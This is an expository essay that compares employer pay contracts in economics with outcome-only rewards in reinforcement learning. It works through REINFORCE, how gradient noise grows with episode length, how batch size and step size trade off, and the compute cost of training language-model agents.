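# Reward variance and credit assignment: what outcome-only rewards cost a learning system

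## Paying for results and learning from results

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. On many long tasks, only the end result can be scored easily and reliably, for example by checking whether a program runs or an answer matches the key. That score doesn't show which choices along the way deserve the credit. Working that out is called credit assignment. Luck makes it harder, because the same system can attempt the same task twice and succeed only once. Reward variance is the spread of rewards across such repeated attempts.

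Economists have long studied a problem that looks similar. An employer who sees what a worker produces, but not how hard the worker tried, can pay for results. Results depend partly on luck, so this makes pay risky, and most people want compensation for bearing risk. The usual remedy is to tie pay less closely to results and, where the employer can see the work itself, to pay for that. The counterpart in machine learning is to reward a system for its steps as well as its results. Whether the economic argument carries over depends on why noise is a problem in each setting.

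### A worker on uncertain pay

The economic model has one employer and one worker. The worker chooses an amount of effort, e, and output is effort plus luck:

y = e + ε

Here ε is random noise that follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance s². It stands for everything outside the worker's control, such as the state of the market or errors in measuring output. Effort costs the worker the equivalent of c·e²/2 in money, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The employer sees y but not e, and pays a + b·y, which is a fixed sum a plus a share b of every unit of output. Economists call b the slope. A slope of zero is a plain salary, while a slope of one lets the worker keep all of any extra output, like a taxi driver who rents the cab for a flat daily fee.

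"Effort" is meant loosely here. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies the same reasoning to a lawyer serving a client and a chief executive answering to a board.

An extra unit of effort earns the worker b in pay and has a marginal cost of c·e, so the worker chooses e = b/c. A steeper slope b increases effort. The noise does not affect this choice because effort does not change the noise.

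The noise matters to how much the worker likes the job. In the version that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out, the worker has constant absolute risk aversion: the worker's dislike of a given gamble is the same whether the worker is rich or poor. In symbols, the worker values a sum of money w, after the cost of effort, at −exp(−r·w), where a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. If w follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the average of that expression works out to

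−exp(−r·(m − r·v/2))

which is exactly the value of receiving m − r·v/2 for certain. The uncertainty has cost the worker r·v/2, and this amount is the risk premium, the extra expected pay that makes the worker willing to accept the gamble. Luck of size ε moves pay by b·ε, so the variance of pay is b²·s² and

risk premium = r·b²·s²/2

The risk premium an employer pays a worker grows with the square of the worker's share of output, so doubling the share quadruples the premium.

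That charge ends up with the employer. The worker can turn the job down, so the fixed sum a has to be large enough for expected pay to cover the cost of effort, the risk premium and whatever the worker could earn elsewhere. Since a only moves money from one side to the other, both sides do best under the slope that makes the total surplus largest. The surplus is expected output minus the cost of effort minus the premium. With e = b/c this becomes

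surplus = b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·s²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives 1/c − b/c − r·b·s² = 0, and so the best slope is

b* = 1/(1 + r·c·s²)

This is the formula in Holmström's lecture for a cost that rises with the square of effort. The slope falls when the worker is more averse to risk or output is a noisier sign of effort. It also falls when c is large, because a worker whose effort barely responds to pay is not worth exposing to much risk.

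The table compares four arrangements when r = 2, c = 1 and s² = 1, assuming that the worker could earn nothing elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Slope on output | Effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker indifferent to risk (r = 0), full slope | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Risk-averse worker, full slope | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Risk-averse worker, best slope | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
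| Risk-averse worker, employer sees and pays for effort | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

At full slope, the risk-averse worker produces one unit on average, but the premium alone equals that output, so both sides would do better without a contract. The best contract cuts the slope to a third and yields a surplus of 0.17, compared with 0.50 for a worker indifferent to risk. Of the 0.33 lost, 0.11 is the premium and 0.22 is the net value of work the worker no longer does because the employer has weakened the incentive in order to reduce the premium.

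The model assumes that pay rises linearly with output, but linear pay is not always the best contract. Holmström recounts the economist James Mirrlees's result that, if the worker chooses effort only once, the employer can get arbitrarily close to the ideal with a flat wage and a severe penalty for extremely bad results. When results follow a bell curve, an extremely bad one is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a worker who does the job properly almost never incurs the penalty. No real contract looks like this. Real workers adjust their effort as they go, and they can time their output to suit a target. A salesperson who is far short of the monthly figure with two days left has good reason to delay sales until the next month. Under linear pay, the next sale earns the same amount regardless of what came before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision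 of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved that linear pay is the best contract when the worker has constant absolute risk aversion and steers output continuously through many small random shocks.

### What paying for effort would fix

Suppose now that the employer can see e. The contract can then promise a fixed wage for one unit of effort and nothing for less. Luck still affects output, but the employer bears that risk and the worker's wage doesn't change. The premium disappears, the worker supplies the full unit, and the surplus returns to 0.50, as in the last row of the table. This is input pay, which depends on what the worker does and not on the result. By what economists call the informativeness principle, an imperfect sign of effort also helps if it carries information that output lacks.

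Input pay is hard for an employer to arrange. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the prize committee's account of Holmström's work, notes that effort may be impossible to observe, hard to describe in advance, or impossible for a court to verify. Any one of these problems is enough to make the employer fall back on paying for results.

In this model, the only advantage of input pay is that it takes luck out of the worker's income. When r is zero, that advantage disappears. The best slope is then one, the worker supplies the full unit of effort without being watched, and the surplus is 0.50 with no premium to pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes this as a franchise contract, in which the worker pays the employer a fixed fee and keeps everything the work brings in. The worker must have enough money to pay the fee and get through bad luck, and the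 output that determines pay must be what the employer actually wants. In their 1991 article, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when the employer's true benefit is too poorly observed to hand over in this way, bad measurement can do harm even if the worker does not mind risk at all. The simple model excludes this problem by assuming that y is both the measure and the benefit.

### A learner that starts from its own attempts

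In reinforcement learning, the worker corresponds to a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. For each situation, or state, the policy assigns a probability to every available action. These probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions of them.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of its states and actions. The horizon, H, is the number of actions in an episode. What counts as one action is partly a choice. If a language model solves a problem in forty lines, the horizon is forty if each line counts as an action, and perhaps a thousand if each word or word fragment does. An outcome reward, R, is given once, at the end of the episode, and depends only on the result.

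One of the simplest methods for learning from such a reward is REINFORCE, named by the computer scientist Ronald Williams. The policy plays out an episode, choosing actions at random according to its current probabilities, and receives a reward. For every action the policy took, the algorithm finds the small change in the parameters that would have made that action more probable in that state. It adds these changes together, multiplies the total by the reward, and moves the parameters a short way in the resulting direction. A positive reward makes everything the policy did in that episode more probable, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the same actions less probable.

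As a formula:

change in θ = α · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(actionₜ | stateₜ)

The parameters are θ, and α is a small number that sets the size of each update. π(actionₜ | stateₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and the sum Σₜ runs over all H steps. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the quantity after it rises fastest. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gives a slightly more general rule that first subtracts a reference value from the reward. That value is zero here.

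The logarithm corrects for how often the policy picks each action. An action picked one time in a hundred has few chances to be reinforced, so each chance has to count for more. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and dividing by a small probability gives the rare action exactly the extra weight it needs. The same identity lets a learner estimate the gradient of expected reward by sampling. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of each trajectory's probability times its reward. Its gradient is therefore the sum of reward times the gradient of the probability, which equals the average of reward times the gradient of the log-probability. The log-probability of a trajectory splits into a sum over steps, and the terms for how the world responds drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ, so REINFORCE needs no knowledge of how the task works.

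For example, a policy might choose once between two options, A and B, with even odds. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%, and success earns a reward of 1. If θ is the log-odds of choosing A, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 when the policy picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. The policy picks A and succeeds in 30% of episodes, each of which raises θ by 0.5α. It picks B and succeeds in 20%, each of which lowers θ by 0.5α. In the remaining 50%, the reward is zero and θ doesn't change. Before multiplying by α, the average change is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, which equals the slope of expected reward at even odds. Williams proved that the two agree in general, including for episodes of many steps with one reward at the end. The policy gradient is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, estimated from sampled episodes.

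### Grading the loaf or grading the kneading

A designer can also give process rewards, which are rewards for intermediate steps of an episode. Someone who learns to bake alone and judges only the finished loaf has an outcome reward. If the loaf is flat, they can't tell from the loaf alone whether the cause was old yeast, too little kneading or a cold kitchen. A baker who watches them work and says the dough is still too wet gives them a process reward.

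For a language model solving a math problem, an outcome reward might be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. If the model makes a mistake in line twelve of forty, REINFORCE gives the eleven correct lines before it the same credit as the mistake. If two errors cancel out, it reinforces both. With a process reward, a person or a second model would score each line separately. That takes far more grading, and the grader can be wrong in ways that an answer key cannot.

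Process rewards are the learner's version of input pay, since they attach to what the learner does along the way. But the economic argument for input pay doesn't carry over, because it depends on noisy outcomes making pay worth less to the worker. REINFORCE optimizes expected reward, and variance does not appear in that objective. A policy that earns 0.5 every time and one that earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half are equally good by that standard. The worker in the table, with r = 2, would value the second prospect at only about 0.28.

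In the economic model, the employer pays the premium because the worker would otherwise leave, but a policy cannot leave. The designer also doesn't spend money on rewards, and doubling every reward only doubles the length of each REINFORCE step. In the economic model's terms, the learner has r = 0, so the best slope is one and there is no need to pay a premium or weaken the reward because of noise in the outcome.

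Yet outcome noise does hurt learners, perhaps because they don't know in advance how their actions affect results. Holmström's worker and employer both know from the start how effort affects the odds of each result, so the worker can choose e = b/c directly, and luck doesn't affect the choice. A learner has to work out these odds from its rewards, one episode at a time. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and that the version with a single reward at the end of each episode was "especially slow". He did not find this surprising, since the method spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the learner did.

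## How one final reward becomes a noisy learning signal

When an episode ends in a single reward, REINFORCE applies that reward to every action the policy took. Suppose a language model answers a question using a search tool and starts with a good search. Any later step can still spoil the answer, so the same search may earn a reward of 1 on one attempt and 0 on the next. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a major obstacle to training language models on tasks with many steps.

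### The same multiplier for every action

The policy gradient that REINFORCE estimates from one episode is

estimate = R · (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_H)

where Xₜ is short for ∇ log π(actionₜ | stateₜ), the direction that makes the action at step t more probable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trace the noise to both factors. The policy picks its actions at random, so the sum of the X's drifts further from zero in longer episodes, as a random walk does. The reward then scales every step by the same outcome, which itself varies from attempt to attempt.

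When a language model receives only a final reward, the gradient estimate is identical whether each token (a word or fragment of a word) or the whole answer counts as one action, because the reward multiplies the same sum in both cases (Jang 2026, *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*).

How much of R has to do with any one action? The law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, gives the answer. For an action that the policy takes in some state,

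Var(R) = Var(E[R | action]) + E[Var(R | action)]

E[R | action] is the average final reward over the episodes in which the policy takes that action at this point. If this average differs between the available actions, the choice matters, and Var(E[R | action]) measures how much. This is the signal. E[Var(R | action)] is the variation that remains among episodes that share the same action at this point. It is noise for judging that action, because it comes from the episode's other actions and from outside chance.

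### A task with H choices

A simple task shows how large these parts can be. In each episode, the policy makes H yes/no choices. It gets each one right with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the final reward is the fraction it gets right. The policy has one parameter per choice, the log-odds of choosing correctly. As in the earlier example with options A and B, Xₜ for that parameter is +0.5 when the choice is right and −0.5 when it is wrong.

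Two choices give four equally likely episodes. The table gives the change in each parameter before REINFORCE multiplies it by the step size α.

| Choices | Reward | Change in θ₁ | Change in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Right, wrong | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, right | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

On average, both parameters move in the right direction. But in half of the episodes the policy makes one mistake, and REINFORCE makes that mistake more likely, because a reward of 0.5 reinforces every action the policy took.

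With H = 100 choices, the reward has a variance of 1/(4H) = 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 0.05. Getting one particular choice right instead of wrong raises the average reward from 0.495 to 0.505. This choice explains 1/(4H²) = 0.000025 of the variance, which is 1% of the total, and the other 99 choices explain the rest.

The noise in the whole gradient is easiest to judge relative to the gradient's size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods using the noise scale, which is the variance of the one-episode gradient estimate, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. Averaging over B episodes divides the variance by B, so the noise scale is roughly the number of episodes at which signal and noise are the same size.

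For the task with H choices, it takes three steps to work out:

1. A parameter moves by +R/2 when its choice is right and by −R/2 when it is wrong. The average reward is 1/H higher in the episodes where the choice is right, so the average move is 1/(4H). There are H parameters, and the squared length of the mean gradient is H · (1/(4H))² = 1/(16H).
2. Each Xₜ has a squared length of 1/4, so the squared length of the estimate is R² · H/4. The average of R² is its squared mean plus its variance, 1/4 + 1/(4H). The average squared length of the estimate is therefore (H + 1)/16.
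3. The variance is the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean, (H + 1)/16 − 1/(16H). Dividing by 1/(16H) gives

noise scale = H² + H − 1

A learner that makes two choices per episode would have to average 5 episodes before the signal in its gradient matched the noise. With ten choices per episode it would need 109 episodes, and with a hundred it would need 10,099, or about a million individual choices.

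Most of that noise would remain even if the reward never varied. If the reward were 0.5 whatever the policy chose, each episode would still move every parameter up or down by 0.25 at random. Gradient variance can therefore be high even when reward variance is zero. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.5 before the update, which is called using a baseline, reduces the noise scale at H = 100 to 99.

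### How the noise grows with the horizon

Going from 10 choices to 100 multiplies the noise scale by about 93, because the gradient variance grows about ninefold and the squared length of the mean gradient shrinks tenfold. In general, much more is known about the variance than about the signal.

Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the variance for a fixed policy and a fixed mix of tasks. They assume that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 however long the episode is, and that the average squared length of each Xₜ is at most some number C that does not depend on H. Then

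gradient variance ≤ C · H

Because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to one, Xₜ averages to zero in every state. The products of X's from different steps then average to zero too. The average squared length of the sum therefore equals the sum of the average squared lengths of the individual X's, which is at most C·H. Multiplying the sum by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot make it longer.

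Jang gives a more pessimistic figure. The variance of a sum of T terms contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances, so in the worst case it could grow with the square of the length. Under the assumptions of Wei and colleagues, however, the covariances are too small in total to cause quadratic growth.

To bound the noise scale as well, Wei and colleagues have to assume that the mean gradient does not shrink as episodes get longer. If its length is always at least m, where m is positive and does not depend on H, then

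noise scale ≤ C·H/m² − 1

which again grows in proportion to H. The task with H choices violates this assumption. Its reward never exceeds 1, so more choices share the same total and each one matters less. This is why its noise scale grows as H² even though its variance grows only as H.

The signal can shrink much faster than that. Suppose the reward is 1 if all H choices are right and 0 otherwise. The noise scale is then 2^H − 1, which is 1,023 for ten choices and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) studies a similar chain of steps in which a single error means failure. The number of attempts needed to judge a correct step grows as one over the probability that the policy gets all the remaining steps right. With a pass/fail reward, the noise can grow exponentially relative to the signal, but the variance itself never exceeds 1/4. Jiang and colleagues' claim that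 the variance of the final reward can grow exponentially with the horizon therefore cannot be literally true of such a reward.

When rewards accumulate over an episode, the variance bound grows faster with H. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) gives a standard bound for REINFORCE. If each step's reward is at most r and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total can reach H·r. Squaring that total adds two more factors of H, so the bound becomes C·r²·H³. This bound still requires a limit on the reward at each step. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) proves that the variance can grow exponentially in unstable linear systems, where small deviations compound and the penalty for them is unbounded.

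The difference between H and H³ comes partly from the units of the reward. If the task with H choices gave one point per right choice instead of the fraction right, every reward would be H times larger. At H = 100, the gradient variance would rise from 6.3 to about 63,000. But the mean gradient would also be 100 times longer, so the noise scale would still be 10,099.

Wei and colleagues also measured these quantities in two simulated control tasks, with horizons of 5, 25 and 200 actions and one reward at the end. In Pendulum the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah it makes a jointed figure run. The variance in HalfCheetah grew with the bound C·H, staying at about 2% of it at all three horizons. The squared length of the mean gradient also grew between the shortest and longest horizons, doubling in HalfCheetah and rising thirtyfold in Pendulum. With an estimator that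 subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts, the noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. These increases were roughly proportional to the fortyfold increase in horizon, although nearly all of the increase in Pendulum came between 5 and 25 actions.

Two tasks are not enough to establish a general law. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that no universal multiplier based on the horizon alone exists, because the variance also depends on the baseline, how the X's vary together and which trajectories the policy tends to produce. The horizon itself depends partly on the policy. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which also derives roughly linear growth under its own assumptions, points out that failed and unproductive actions can make an episode much longer than the shortest successful one. A less skilled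 policy may therefore face a noisier gradient than a more skilled one on the same task.

### Outside luck, the policy's own choices, and delay

In the previous section's economic model, all the randomness came from outside the worker. A learner's policy also picks actions at random, which adds a second source. Li applies the law of total variance at every step of an episode to split the variance of the final reward into two sums, one for the environment's randomness and one for the policy's. The environment is random when the same action in the same state can lead to different results, for example because a web page sometimes fails to load. If every action has only one possible consequence, the environment's sum is zero.

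In the task with H choices, the same hundred choices always earn the same reward and the grader never makes a mistake, so the noise scale of 10,099 comes entirely from the policy's own sampling. Each choice contributes 1% of the reward's variance, which is signal for that choice and noise for the other 99.

A language model solving a math problem without tools is in much the same position. Adding a given token to the text always produces the same longer text, and a given answer always gets the same grade from an answer key. The reward still varies between attempts because the model writes something different each time.

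*Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) measured the sources of gradient variance in CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Each episode began with the pole almost exactly upright. The paper took the part of the gradient that belongs to the action at step 100 and split its variance into what arose before the action, from the action itself and afterwards. While the policy was improving fastest, the variance from afterwards was about as large as the variance from the action itself, and about ten times the variance from before. Because the physics was deterministic, the variance from afterwards could only have come from the policy's later actions. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in a simulated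 humanoid. Once the expected reward for each state was subtracted, the rest of the trajectory contributed far more variance than the choice of action did.

Some variation in reward is useful, because a policy that always made the same choices would get the same reward every time and learn nothing about the alternatives. Reducing the policy's randomness, even gradually, can also make the learning signal noisier. Han and Yang calculated the noise scale of REINFORCE exactly for linear systems with deterministic dynamics, and found that it typically rises as the policy approaches the optimum and its actions become less random. The same happens in the task with a hundred choices: if the policy gets each choice right 90% of the time instead of 50%, the noise scale rises from 10,099 to about 88,500, mainly because the mean gradient gets shorter. Both results are for REINFORCE without a baseline.

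An unreliable grader adds further noise. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, consider grading errors that average to zero and do not depend on what the policy did. Such errors leave the mean gradient unchanged and add at most a separate amount to the variance that exact rewards would produce. In the task with a hundred choices, a grader whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the noise scale from 10,099 to 10,499. Luck in the environment has the same effect if it shifts the final reward regardless of the policy's choices, which makes it the closest counterpart to the ε in the employer's model. An error that consistently favours certain actions instead changes the average direction of the update, and more episodes do not remove it.

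Delay is separate from this noise, because the formula H² + H − 1 counts choices, not time. A policy that made all hundred choices at once and received its reward immediately would still have a noise scale of 10,099, while one that made a single choice and waited a year for the result would have a noise scale of 1. People easily confuse delay with noise because a long wait usually leaves room for many other actions and chance events. The 2026 survey treats the distance between an action and its consequences as a separate problem, in which an agent may choose a strategy in its first turn and see the effects only many turns later, through an increasingly indirect chain of causes. A delayed reward also makes the learner wait, even when it is clear which choice earned the reward.

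## What the noise costs and who pays for it

A designer can make the policy gradient less noisy by averaging over more episodes, but running episodes takes time and money. How many are worth running depends on how much more the learner gains from a less noisy update. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) uses the noise scale to answer that question for machine learning in general.

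### How far to trust a noisy gradient

A learner averages its gradient estimates over a batch of B episodes and then makes one update. Let G be the length of the mean gradient and V the variance of a one-episode estimate. If expected reward kept rising at the same rate along the way, an update with step size α would gain α·G² on average. In fact the slope changes as the parameters move. The curvature, L, measures how fast it changes, and a move of length d loses about L·d²/2 as a result. The averaged estimate has a mean squared length of G² + V/B, which gives

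expected improvement = α·G² − (L·α²/2)·(G² + V/B)

Noise drops out of the first term because its errors average to zero. It stays in the second because errors in either direction lower the expected reward, so they don't cancel. Noise can therefore hurt even a learner that is indifferent to risk in its reward.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives G² − L·α·(G² + V/B) = 0. With v = V/G², the noise scale, the solution is

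best step = (1/L) / (1 + v/B)

best improvement = (G²/2L) / (1 + v/B)

With a noise scale of 1,000, a batch of 100 episodes gives about 9% of the improvement of a noiseless update, a batch of 1,000 gives 50%, and a batch of 9,000 gives 90%.

A step that is too long is worse than one that is too short. At twice the best step size, the expected improvement is zero, and beyond that the policy gets worse on average. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the step size that would be ideal without noise, 1/L, is twice the best one, so a learner that ignored the noise would make no progress on average.

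McCandlish and colleagues call using the same L in every direction unrealistic, but found that this simplification usually changes the noise scale by only a small constant factor. Another complication is that the update rules common in language-model training depend mostly on the gradient's direction, not its length. Noise then turns the update away from the right direction. For an unbiased estimate, Wei and colleagues approximate the average cosine of the angle between the update and the right direction as 1/√(1 + v/B), so a batch equal to the noise scale keeps about 71% of the gain from a short step of fixed length.

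### The resemblance to the pay slope

The best step has the same form as the best pay slope in the economic model, 1/(1 + r·c·s²). In both cases, a noisier measure calls for a weaker response. To see how close the match is, write the learner's step as a fraction x of the noiseless step 1/L. The two quantities to maximize are then

improvement = (G²/L) · [x − (x²/2)·(1 + v/B)]

surplus = (1/c) · [b − (b²/2)·(1 + r·c·s²)]

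The ratio v/B plays the same role for a learner as r·c·s² does for the risk-averse worker in the earlier table, where r·c·s² was 2. A learner with v/B = 2 should likewise take a third of the noiseless step, and it gets a third of the noiseless improvement.

This compares two simple models and is not a published theorem about pay and learning. The formulas match because each model has a benefit proportional to the response and a penalty that grows with its square.

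An employer who lowers the slope gets less effort for as long as the contract lasts, while a designer who shortens the step gets slower progress towards the same goal, at least in this model (noise can also change where learning ends, as the discussion of baselines will show). Shrinking the reward itself wouldn't help the designer, because that leaves the noise scale unchanged.

The parallel fails when there are many learners or many workers. A thousand copies of a policy can attempt tasks, average their gradients and apply a single update to their shared parameters. If their luck is independent, the variance falls to V/1,000. An employer who hires a thousand workers with independent luck can predict average output very well, but each worker's pay still depends on their own luck, so the employer owes a thousand full risk premiums. The workers could average out their luck by pooling their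 output and splitting the pay equally, but each would then keep only a thousandth of what their own effort added and would have little reason to make any. Copies of a policy don't choose how hard to try, so averaging their gradients doesn't create this incentive problem.

Averaging works less well if the copies make the same errors. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives a variance formula for batches that contain several attempts at each problem. One term in the formula reflects what those attempts have in common, and only adding more problems is sure to shrink it. The effect may be small in practice. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics with 128 problems and 8 attempts at each, then with 64 problems and 16 attempts at each, and progress was similar for the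 same total number of attempts (*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026).

### Paying in episodes or in updates

A larger batch makes each update better but uses more episodes. The table shows the trade-off for a learner that would need 100 updates without noise, assuming the noise scale stays at 1,000 and the learner always takes the best step.

| Episodes per update | Improvement per update, compared with no noise | Updates needed | Total episodes |
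|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 200 | 200,000 |
| 9,000 | 90% | 111 | 1,000,000 |
| 99,000 | 99% | 101 | 10,000,000 |

Updates have to happen one after another, so their number limits how quickly training can finish. The number of episodes largely determines the price. A batch equal to the noise scale needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of episodes. The total cannot fall below 100,000 episodes, however small the batch, because that minimum is the number of noiseless updates times the noise scale. Doubling the noise scale therefore doubles the minimum number of episodes, and with it the lowest possible price.

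Longer episodes can increase the total number of actions a learner needs, because it needs more episodes and each one contains more actions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, signal equals noise after about 720 actions at the shortest horizon Wei and colleagues tested and after about 806,000 at the longest.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the trade-off by training at many batch sizes on image recognition, language and game-playing tasks, tuning the step size separately for each batch size. The curve relating updates to training examples fitted well in most cases. The measured noise scale also predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where that batch ranged from 20 images to thousands of game observations and beyond. For the five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2, they measured a noise scale of at least 10 million observations but lacked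 the resources for the runs needed to test it. The largest useful batch typically grew at least tenfold during training, so late progress needs many more episodes than early progress.

More recently, Li and colleagues varied the batch size from 512 to 32,768 attempts. Up to 8,192, the model learned about as much per attempt with larger batches as with smaller ones, and the length of the averaged gradient fell almost as fast as one over the square root of the batch size. This pattern is expected when the estimate is mostly noise. At 16,384 and above, the model learned less per attempt.

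These results required increasing the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When the batch doubled and the step size stayed the same, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score. With the step size adjusted, larger batches cut training time by up to 29% on the same hardware. Part of the reason is that a graphics processor (GPU) generating text spends much of its time loading the model's parameters, and each load can serve many attempts.

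### Setting the step from measured noise

If the best step depends on the noise scale, a training program could measure the noise and adjust the step as it goes. Huang and colleagues built a method that does this, called OBLR-PO, and first released it in November 2025. It splits each batch into smaller parts and compares how much their gradients disagree with how long the average gradient is. It then sets

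step = α₀ / (1 + v/N)

where α₀ is a base step that stands in for the unknown 1/L, and N is the number of problems in the batch. Counting problems instead of attempts is cautious, since it allows for attempts at the same problem having identical errors. They prove that if the learner uses the exact best step throughout, the average squared length of the gradient over T updates shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√T. Noise slows the approach to a level stretch of the reward surface but does not prevent it.

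They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each update used 256 attempts, 8 at each of 32 problems, while the noise scale averaged between 13,400 and 17,400 attempts, depending on the method. By the formula for the best improvement, each update could achieve less than 2% of the improvement that a noiseless update would.

Huang and colleagues added the adaptive step to three existing training methods, and it matched or improved accuracy while changing the time per update by no more than 2%. Their full method also subtracts a specially weighted baseline from the reward. With that baseline, switching from a fixed step to the adaptive one raised accuracy from 85.9% to 87.2% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and from 71.8% to 72.2% on the harder MATH-500. Accuracy also rose from 55% to 57.5% on AMC23, a gain of one problem out of 40, but fell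 from 25.7% to 24.6% on OlympiadBench.

These differences are small, and Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The experiment also tested only mild adjustments, because the program kept the step between 0.007 and 0.02, close to the fixed step of 0.01 in the other runs. The formula alone allows far larger changes. The baseline adds more computing time than the adaptive step, raising the time per update from about 39 seconds to 67.

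### Who gets the bill

Whoever trains the policy pays for all the episodes, mostly in computing time. If the learner controls a physical robot, the trainer also pays for wear on its motors and joints. An employer pays a worker a risk premium for as long as the worker's pay depends on luck, whereas the money spent on noisy training goes to suppliers of chips, electricity and software, and the spending stops when training does.

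*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes training a language model agent with outcome rewards alone on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The run used 259,200 episodes averaging about 42 turns and took roughly 2,690 GPU-hours, or 37 GPU-seconds per episode, including the updates. At that rate, the learner in the table would need about 1,140 GPU-hours with batches of 100 episodes, 2,080 with batches of 1,000 and 10,400 with batches of 9,000.

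Other tasks take more compute. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained models to operate a computer through its screen, using a pool of 2,000 virtual machines. A run of 1,000 updates took about 23,000 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 61,000 for the larger one. Generating the episodes used most of that compute.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) puts the commercial price of long computer-use episodes at about $1.40 each for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Kimi-K3, plus roughly 65 cents for another model to judge the result. At that price, the 200,000 episodes in the table's second row would cost about $280,000 before judging. This is only a rough guide, because a company training its own model would pay for hardware instead of the provider's retail price.

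A pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit of information for each of these episodes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimated that training on long chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 generated tokens. The AppWorld episodes averaged about 11,000 tokens.

Part of the training time is spent waiting. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for training a software-writing agent on 32 GPUs. One update with 128 episodes took 366 seconds, of which generating text took only 54%, computing the update 23%, and starting the software environments 15%. When an environment failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds. In a run on more than 3,000 GPUs, the slowest update took an hour and a half, and the GPUs that compute updates were idle for up to 62% of the time while they waited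 for enough episodes to finish.

The step that uses the most compute varies between systems. Generation took about 80% of the GPU time when Wei and colleagues trained command-line agents without a critic. In *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), which trains a model to control simulated robots, the updates used more compute than generation, because every call to the model in a long episode becomes a separate training example with its own images. Its failed episodes also took longer than its successful ones, since most of them continued until they ran out of time or another budget. Successes averaged 4.9 minutes and failures 13.5 in one set of tasks, and 4.2 and 15.5 minutes in another.

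## When no attempt succeeds

If every episode fails, the system learns nothing from the computing time it has used. Averaging over more episodes makes a noisy signal clearer, but it doesn't help when every reward is zero.

Tasks with many steps can easily end up this way. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if every step is right, and the policy gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then succeeds in 12% of attempts at a 20-step task and in about 1 in 38,000 at a 100-step task. At the 100-step rate, the AppWorld training run described earlier would have produced about seven successes in its 259,200 episodes. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative simulated task in which the first success took more than 12 million samples.

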